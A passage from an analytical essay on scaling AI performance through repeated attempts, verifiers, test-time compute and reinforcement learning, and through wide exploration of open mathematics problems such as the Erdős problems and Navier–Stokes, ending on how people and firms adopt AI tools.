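The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so it limits the chance of submitting a right answer however many attempts are made. In the example with p = 2%, a hundred attempts give a 64% chance of submitting a right answer, although they include one 87% of the time. Unlimited further attempts would raise the 64% by only 3 points.

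*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on repeated attempts, shows the same gap. It had models try each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The 56% counts a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, so a programmer without such good tests would have gained less from the 250 attempts.

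Mathematics word problems had no automatic checker. When the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, a small Llama 3 model's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the accuracy of the best of three common methods for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting, one of the three, picks the most frequent answer, so it misses a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts.

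Repeated attempts could still save money. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

Iyengar reused Brown and colleagues' data in October 2026 and showed that the simple formula can greatly overestimate coverage when applied to an average success rate. The small Llama model solved the average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts help most on problems the model solves occasionally, and they don't help on problems it has no chance of solving. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

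Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second one. Iyengar calculated that mixing the Llama model with Google's Gemma-7B would gain 5 points if their failures were unrelated, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Better generators can also make verification harder. On a set of short programming exercises, the original tests wrongly passed 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only in cases that the tests leave out. Iyengar found a similar effect with models trained to score answers. Adjusting the pass mark for each generator removed the effect, but ordinary pass-or-fail tests have no pass mark to adjust.

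More checking does not always fix the problem either. When eight language models judged answers to mathematics problems, at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers, and taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine judgements added 4.8 points when there were 64 attempts to choose from. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that breaks a mathematical proof into ever smaller parts and looks for errors in each. The share of bad proofs it caught rose as the parts got smaller, then levelled off.

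Formal proof checkers largely avoid this difficulty. If a model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so f is practically zero and higher coverage leads directly to more solved problems.

### Many agents at once

Unlike separate attempts, agents running in parallel can divide a job, as the copies of a model do in Codex, share what they find, and avoid repeating each other's work. This saves time and gives each agent less to read. But if the agents are all trying to solve the same problem, the arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies. Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses.

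*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives some evidence on how to divide computation between the stages of solving a problem. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In the system tested, several agents explore possible rules in parallel, a later stage turns their ideas into a precise solution, and ordinary code checks the solution against the examples. Extra attempts at the later stage brought diminishing returns. Adding explorers to widen the range of ideas appeared to be the better use of computation.

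Even very different agents leave some problems unsolved. Iyengar examined 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults. Together, the systems fixed 474 of the faults, and none fixed the other 26. The figure of 474 is optimistic for a user, who would have to know which system's fix to trust for each fault.

In many such teams, the division of labour comes only from the prompts. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research group tracking AI trends, argued in August 2025 that this was unlikely to last and that developers would train agents to work together, according to the group's *AI software progress*. If they are right, part of the future gain from running many agents will depend on new training.

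### When extra computation can replace a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, directly tested whether extra compute at inference can substitute for training. They ran a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics questions, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model got them right. The model could use the extra compute to revise its own answers or to search through possible solutions, guided by a verifier that scored each step. Choosing the method to suit each question's difficulty worked as well as picking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

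They then compared the model with one about 14 times larger, which gave a single answer to each question. The larger model costs more to train and also more to run, so the smaller one can use all of that saving for inference. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about 2. For the totals to match, the owner of the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

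M + 3(M − 1)/R

where M is the ratio of the models' sizes and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it read in pre-training. With M = 14, the three values of R that they tested work out as follows.

| Tokens generated in use, relative to pre-training (R) | Extra inference the smaller model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | About 258 times |
| 0.79 | About 63 times |
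| 22 | About 16 times |

The computation saved by training a smaller model is spread over all the answers it gives, so a lightly used model can spend much more on each answer than a heavily used one. In the experiment, extra inference usually beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. The larger model usually did better on hard questions or when R was high, and extra inference achieved very little on the hardest questions.

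The comparison favored inference in two ways. Snell and colleagues gave the larger model no extra compute for answering, and they didn't count the compute used to measure each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question. They also had to fine-tune the smaller model before it could revise its answers usefully, because prompting alone didn't work.

Later results have mostly followed this pattern, but they make the size gap look less important. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model, given enough inference, beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the same kind of mathematics questions. The small model used a separately trained verifier, and the best way to use the compute again depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a simplified mathematical model, in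 which extra inference beats extra training only if the verifier is good and the task is easy enough.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked which model a developer should train if users will sample it many times, rather than taking finished models as given. A standard rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Once they included the computation used by repeated attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more tokens, because each attempt then takes less computation. They confirmed this by training such models, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. Still, the result suggests that a developer who plans to rely on extra computation at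 inference should train a different model for that purpose.

Repeated attempts may be a better substitute for more reinforcement learning than for more pre-training. In experiments with models of up to 680 million parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that more reinforcement learning barely changed the larger models' chance of success within 16 attempts, but more pre-training could raise it.

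### Who gets the credit for reasoning models

Reasoning models came from new training, but they also write much longer answers, and Ord argues that most of their gain came from the length. In an earlier analysis, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths and measured how far the base model fell below it at the same length. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning. On hard competition mathematics, training accounted for 6 points and reasoning up to 30 times as long accounted for 28. On graduate-level science questions, training accounted for 9 points and longer reasoning for 15.

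Ord next considers what happens when developers add more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 announcement included a second chart, in which 100 times as much reinforcement-learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. The slope is about half that of the inference chart, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute but, by Ord's estimate, 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A later chart for o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Calculating directly from the scores, the rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much compute on the o1 chart and 7,400 times as much on the o3 chart. Ord's rounded estimate is therefore somewhat high, but both figures are still far above the 100-fold increase needed for inference.

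Comparisons between models fit the same rule. o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. This fits the rule if OpenAI again increased reinforcement learning tenfold, which Ord assumed but could not confirm.

For pre-training, by contrast, Ord cites older estimates that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match the gain from 100 times as much training compute. On his figures, then, the same proportional increase in compute helps most in pre-training, less in inference and least in reinforcement learning.

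A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can be worthwhile when the starting amount is very small. In Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training, and every later answer needs a third of the tokens. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Some developers may have started from a somewhat higher level. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1, a model comparable to o1, used about 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

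Ho and his colleague Arden Berg used the same two Claude models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They estimated the compute-equivalent gain of the reasoning models at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. They then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning switched off and on, and found that switching it on accounted for about half of the gain, measured in factors of compute.

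Much of the disagreement comes from how each side counts longer answers. Even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ho and Berg credited that extra length to training, while Ord credited it to inference. Ord's split holds length fixed, so it probably measures the effect of training at equal length more accurately. Ho and Berg called their own estimates highly uncertain.

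Neither split shows what longer reasoning would have done without the training. If the base model had written 30 times as much, it might have gained only 2 points on the mathematics test. That figure is invented, but a small gain is plausible because Snell and colleagues had trouble with revision by models not trained for it. Counting the longer reasoning first would then attribute 32 of the 34 points to training, compared with 6 in Ord's order. Training made long reasoning productive, and the long reasoning then produced most of the gain. Users can therefore get much of this gain by paying for more tokens, but only if they already have a reasoning model.

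Public comparisons also mix in other changes. In a February 2026 comment on the forum version of Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), a reader called Peter objected that two released models can differ in their base model, the rest of their post-training and how the testers ran them. For instance, Ho and Berg thought OpenAI might have built o3 on a newer base model than GPT-4o. A clean test would require training several versions of one base model and comparing them at the same token budget, which is hard to do outside AI companies.

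Peter's other objection is that developers needn't keep paying for long inference on every answer. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more directly, so spending on inference becomes an investment in training. This is a good objection to Ord's expectation that future gains will mostly need ever longer answers, but it depends on how accurate the check is. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, shows that if the check wrongly accepts results at a fixed rate, invalid results can enter the stored collection faster than new genuine ones and influence what the system generates later. With the 1% verifier described above, a third of the new training examples would be wrong.

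Ord's forecast has held up less well than his measurements. He wrote in late 2025, when pre-training seemed to have stalled, and concluded that inference was the remaining way to turn more compute into better performance. OpenAI's later figures suggest that pre-training has since sped up, though Ord doubts them. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, noted in its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (April 2026) that nobody had yet independently audited his chain of estimates. It also listed newer experiments in which changes to the training method got reinforcement learning past earlier plateaus. By then Ord was speaking of an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

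### Where extra computation stops helping

A long chain of reasoning does not mean that the model is making progress. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that open reasoning models consistently used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, as they kept working on problems beyond their ability. Ho and Berg saw essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined. Improvement was also slight on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

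The most recent measurements come from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and tested many models at several effort settings without tools. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each. Models could nearly always solve at least one variant even at low effort, so more effort mainly made them more consistent.

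A little reasoning often brought most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort was enough for 78% of that improvement. Other models varied widely in how much they lost when reduced from the highest setting to low effort. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18. The newer model scored higher than the older one at the highest setting but lower at low effort.

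The type of question mattered even more. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of all wrong answers across 18 models. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. A scaffold that let it enlarge part of the image might help more than extra tokens.

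*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found an even larger gap on 85 problems that require looking back and forth across an image. Of six models run at their highest effort settings, the best was GPT-5.5, which solved 10.6% of the problems, while people averaged 96.1%.

Newer models have done better on vision without longer reasoning. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%, both at the highest setting, though the margins of error overlap slightly. GPT-6.2 Astra used about half as many reasoning tokens as GPT-6 Astra across the whole test.

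## Trying existing models on many unsolved problems

Extra computation helps only with problems that someone has given to a model. People can also get more from a finished model by giving it problems that nobody has tried on it, checking the answers and learning where it is strong. Mathematicians and AI companies did a lot of this exploration in 2026, and it produced some of the year's most surprising results. The biggest results mostly came from new models that their developers had not yet released, so exploration only partly explains them.

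### How exploration works

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a small, unusually well-documented exploration of unsolved math problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems, and 652 were still open in summer 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he thought were both important and hard. Epoch AI needed each one written in Lean, a proof-checking language. A Google project had already translated 50, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18.

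Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with $300 of compute, 72 hours of working time and an offline library of mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and a slightly changed scaffold. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, and problem 126 in all four. It also solved three new problems at least once, but each of those solutions cost more than $300, so Astra would not have reached them within the original budget. Another 172 attempts across most of the remaining problems produced no solutions. A success is therefore often evidence of a lasting ability, since it can usually be repeated, but a failure is weaker evidence of inability because a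 bigger budget might have been enough.

Developers can't determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, and their usual tests don't help much with open problems. Those tests mostly use questions with known answers, which are easy to score. Astra got 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an exam of very difficult mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but it solved only two of Bloom's problems, or 3%. OpenAI couldn't have predicted which two from the FrontierMath score. Finding out requires attempting each problem, and one $300 attempt at each of the 652 open Erdős problems would cost almost $200,000.

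People who announce results from exploration often leave out the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged there were some it had failed to solve.

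In Epoch AI's test, the cheapest successful attempts at the five solved problems cost about $1,600 together, but the whole exploration cost more than $220,000. Counting only those successes would understate the cost more than a hundredfold. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper reporting the test, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's list of common flaws in announcements of AI results, which includes hidden costs and unreported help from people.

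### Navier–Stokes with older and newer models

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official problem statement allows either a proof that singularities never form or an example where one does, and the example may include a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

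In September 2026, two groups announced closely related results within a day of each other. One was a pair of mathematicians who had used released models, and the other was an OpenAI team with a new model. This is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison between making better use of existing models and training new ones.

The mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but was collaborating privately. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) reports that they worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that a smooth force can produce a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Buckmaster credits the underlying idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who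 spent several years constructing singularities with rougher forces. Lean confirmed the new proof, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, Buckmaster told Scientific American, so the pair began working through it step by step.

OpenAI started training its new internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set the model to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, the Euler problem with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group grew to about 10,000 agents and had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra spent another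 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

A new model went further in less than four days than two experts had gone in a year with older ones, but it also used far more computation. The Navier–Stokes agents generated about 130 billion tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI executives spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster paid for his group's tools from his research funds.

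The Euler results allow a fairer comparison, because OpenAI spent much less on that problem. At the rate the Navier–Stokes agents produced tokens, 100 agents working for 50 hours would cost about $40,000 at Astra's prices. The cost could perhaps be a few times higher, because the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents probably didn't all run for the full 88 hours. A well-funded mathematician could afford that. OpenAI's result is also arguably stronger, because a force of zero is a smooth force. The new model does seem to have been much better at this kind of problem.

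The rumour makes even the Euler comparison harder to interpret. Someone who believes that a problem has been solved has much more reason to spend heavily on it. Willison compares this to computer security, where people can set agents to find a software flaw after hearing only that one exists. OpenAI had this kind of information when it began its exploration, but Buckmaster and Alpöge did not when they started.

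Scientific American reports that Buckmaster also alleges OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says that it gave separate groups of agents all the official versions of the problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The company says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, the new model was trained on some of the work it is being compared with.

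People guided the search as well. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. Staff chose the easier problems and redirected the agents after seeing the importance of the Euler result. They also used Codex to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. This skilled exploration deserves some of the credit, whatever model they used.

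OpenAI's model was still being trained, so it was not strictly an existing model. Partway through the work, the team switched the agents to a version with more training. A clean test of existing models would run GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra in the same system, with the same prompts and the same 130 billion tokens.

The dispute over credit could affect how much outsiders explore. According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write the paper on its Navier–Stokes result but didn't want Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement, and it recognises the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force. According to Axios, the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who decide they can't will probably avoid using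 the best models on their best problems.

### The October release

OpenAI next tried the same internal model on far more problems. By 21 September it had solved more than 100, and on 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers covered roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted.

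At release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so a person still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. This is sometimes easy. For example, one of the most important results limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

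The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes work used at least 6,500 times as many tokens. The October results therefore depended much more on trying thousands of problems than on spending heavily on each, though OpenAI says the zeta-function result did not come from its standard procedure.

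The three-hour figure covers only successful attempts. If each failure cost the same as a success, attempting the 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Failures probably cost more than successes, because a model that finds no proof tends to continue until its budget runs out, as happened in every failed attempt in Epoch AI's benchmark. Even several times $17,000 would be a low price for solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for years.

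| Exploration | Model | Reported or estimated cost | Result | Cost includes failed problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Roughly $2,000, perhaps per problem | 10 problems solved | No |
| Epoch AI, fixed budget | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | About $20,000 | 2 of 68 solved | Yes |
| Epoch AI, all attempts | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Over $220,000 | 5 of 68 solved | Yes |
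| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Internal model, still in training | About $6.5 million at Astra's prices | 1 problem solved | No; about $15 million with the other problems |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Internal model | $100 to $1,000 per result | 372 of about 4,000 solved at least in part | No |

New training clearly contributed a good deal to the October results. OpenAI has compared the internal model with GPT-6 Astra on open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* links to that comparison where it reports that the pace of the new model's progress surprised the company's own mathematicians. They knew Astra well, so the new model would hardly have surprised them if Astra could have solved most of the same problems with three hours of thinking.

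Success rates from different announcements are a poor measure of the improvement. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, five times the October figure. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the lists of problems probably differed.

Epoch AI's test is better evidence, because all five models had the same problems and budget. Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none. This is unlikely to be luck, because Astra solved those two ten times out of ten, always for less than $300. Training had made at least these two problems solvable at that price. The sample is small, and the test compares Astra with its predecessors, so it can't show how much the internal model added.

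Later results on two of the same questions were stronger. The October proof showed that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. In November Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, under which all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Lean version was 17.4 million lines long.

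The other question is how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. One of OpenAI's ten results in August was a lower bound of about n⁴/log n for an n-by-n table, but only for a restricted kind of calculation. On 23 November Anthropic proved that general calculations need at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so the new bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, later the same day. Two companies reached nearly the same result with different models, which suggests that the ability was not peculiar to one model. We can't tell how much of the progress came from training, because neither company held the effort fixed between August and November.

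### Results from released and previewed models

The results people have obtained with existing models are a better test of exploration on its own. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

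Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. *FrontierMath Erdős* identifies the model as Claude Fable 5. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A mathematician can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse.

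Fable 5 is also one of the models that solved none of Bloom's 68 problems in Epoch AI's test. Nobody could have told from that result that it could help settle a famous conjecture in another area. Results like this are the best argument for trying a finished model on many kinds of problem before concluding that it has nothing more to offer.

An example from cryptography is HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a strength of 128 bits, for example, this would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

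The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of tokens, at least a hundred times the average for an October result. The researcher's prompts also mattered. In one that Willison quotes, the researcher told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The researcher knew enough to choose a worthwhile target and demand more than a minor flaw, and the attack may have depended on that knowledge as much as on the budget.

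Outsiders have also begun trying newly released models on more problems. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) describes LuminaBench, a project that solved 15 open problems with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Lean checked the proofs, and the project had Claude Opus 5.5 audit them. We can't tell much about the problems' importance from how many were solved, since many problems remain open only because few people have tried them. Bloom's catalogue contains many such problems, which is why Epoch AI asked him to choose from it.

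Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof may still be the most impressive result from existing models. They used Astra only to write up and audit their arguments, so the mathematics came from people working with older models. The proof also shows how much expert time such work can take. A project that needs two mathematicians for a year is much harder to repeat on 4,000 problems than one that needs three hours of computation.

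### Fields where answers are slow to check

Quick checking became possible in mathematics only recently, and only for some answers. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose answers needed expert review. Staff suggested strategies for the model to retry and asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, staff chose the best of several attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. The organisers held a more formal round later in the year, again with expert reviewers, and Scientific American reported that the results were useful but flawed.

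Lean replaces much of that labour, but proofs must first be translated into its formal language, which can make them far longer. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, published in May, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the difference came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet translated. Checking now takes little human work partly because models have become good enough to write translations this long, and that improvement came largely from training.

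A checked proof may also take a long time to become useful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. Wide exploration can produce proofs much faster than people can read them, so capability may improve well before there is any economic gain.

Some other fields resemble mathematics in this respect. A security researcher can run an attack to see whether it works, and a programmer can time a program to see whether it is faster. But a proposed drug may need years of trials, and the effects of an economic policy may never be clear.

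Suppose that 6% of a model's proposals are right, about the share of October problems that OpenAI counted as fully solved, and that testing each proposal takes a month in a laboratory and costs $10,000 (both invented figures). Finding one correct proposal would then take about 17 experiments and cost $170,000, plus perhaps $17,000 for the model. Making the model free would save less than a tenth of the total, while raising the share of correct proposals to 12% would save almost half. When checking is expensive, how often the model is right matters much more than how many attempts it makes, so cheap mass exploration like October's would lose most of its advantage. If the laboratory test sometimes passes wrong answers, repeated attempts would also let more of them through.

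When results take longer to check, researchers also take longer to learn what the model can do. OpenAI found out within about 50 hours that its agents could solve the Euler problem, and it immediately moved thousands of them to a related one. A chemist whose experiments take a month can change course only about a dozen times a year. If new models came out as quickly as GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4, the chemist could finish one round of experiments before the next release.

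## Wider and deeper use by people and firms

Most people who use AI want help with ordinary work, such as reading contracts, checking invoices and fixing software. Existing models can already do a good deal of it, but several things still have to happen before that ability produces any economic value.

Before a company lawyer can use an AI model to review supplier contracts, the company has to pay for the model and allow staff to show it confidential documents. The lawyer also has to know what to ask. A summary might save ten minutes, while a comparison of every clause with the company's standard terms might save an afternoon, but someone who thinks of AI as a search engine may never ask for the comparison. To make it, the model needs a connection to the company's terms and past contracts. Without one, it can only go by what contracts usually contain, and it will miss the clause that this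 company never accepts. The lawyer then has to check the answer, which can take as long as the original job if a mistake would be expensive. Finally, the company may have to reorganise its work, because a faster review gains almost nothing if the contract still waits two weeks for the finance department's approval.

Losses at these five steps compound. If four in five workers got past each step, and the steps were independent, only about a third would get past all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A better model helps with some of the steps, because it makes fewer mistakes to check for and can do more with a vague request. Other obstacles, such as a ban on uploading documents or a queue in the finance department, would remain.

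### OpenAI's measure of the gap

OpenAI's best-known figures on capability overhang come from *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026). To measure how demanding each person's use was, the company counted the reasoning tokens ChatGPT generated for them. It included only Plus subscribers, who pay the same price and have the same models and tools. The user at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The difference per message was almost threefold, so the heavy users presumably also sent more than twice as many messages.

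The same restriction makes countries harder to compare. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading ones used 3 times as many reasoning tokens per subscriber as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI notes that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users. A country could therefore rank near the top because only its most intensive users pay, even if most of its people never use ChatGPT.

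heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that nobody can derive productivity from these figures, let alone show that heavier use causes it. The German technology site also points out that OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models. OpenAI concedes part of this in a footnote, which calls the comparison "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't measure the most that the tools can do.

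The objection is right. Some people have harder questions than others, so the 95th percentile would be well above the median even if every subscriber used ChatGPT perfectly. Token counts also depend on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on Google's exam of easy questions while using about half as many reasoning tokens, so switching to a more efficient model like this would look like shallower use.

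OpenAI also reports in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) that 19% of monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, had never tried data analysis, compared with 3% of daily users. For reasoning, the shares were 14% and 1%. heise online replies that the people who had never tried data analysis may work in jobs with no data to analyse. Regular users evidently do find the tools, so most of the people who have never tried them are occasional users. They may not know what the tools can do, or they may have little use for them.

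A comparison within one occupation avoids part of heise online's objection. OpenAI found that among data analysts, who all have data to analyse, those at the 95th percentile used the data-analysis tool 16 times as much as the median. Some may prefer other software, but a difference that large is better evidence of unused ability than the 19%.

OpenAI's evidence that deeper use saves more time is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. On average, they said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. Those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used 8 times as many credits, OpenAI's unit of paid use, as those who reported saving nothing. But people whose work suits AI will both use it more and save more time, so a colleague with different work might use just as many credits and save nothing. The savings are also the workers' own estimates.

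### The same agent in different workplaces

Codex is a better test of whether people leave AI abilities unused, because OpenAI can compare its own staff with outsiders who have the same agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and several universities, makes this comparison with usage records up to 11 June 2026. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so that nobody had to read them.

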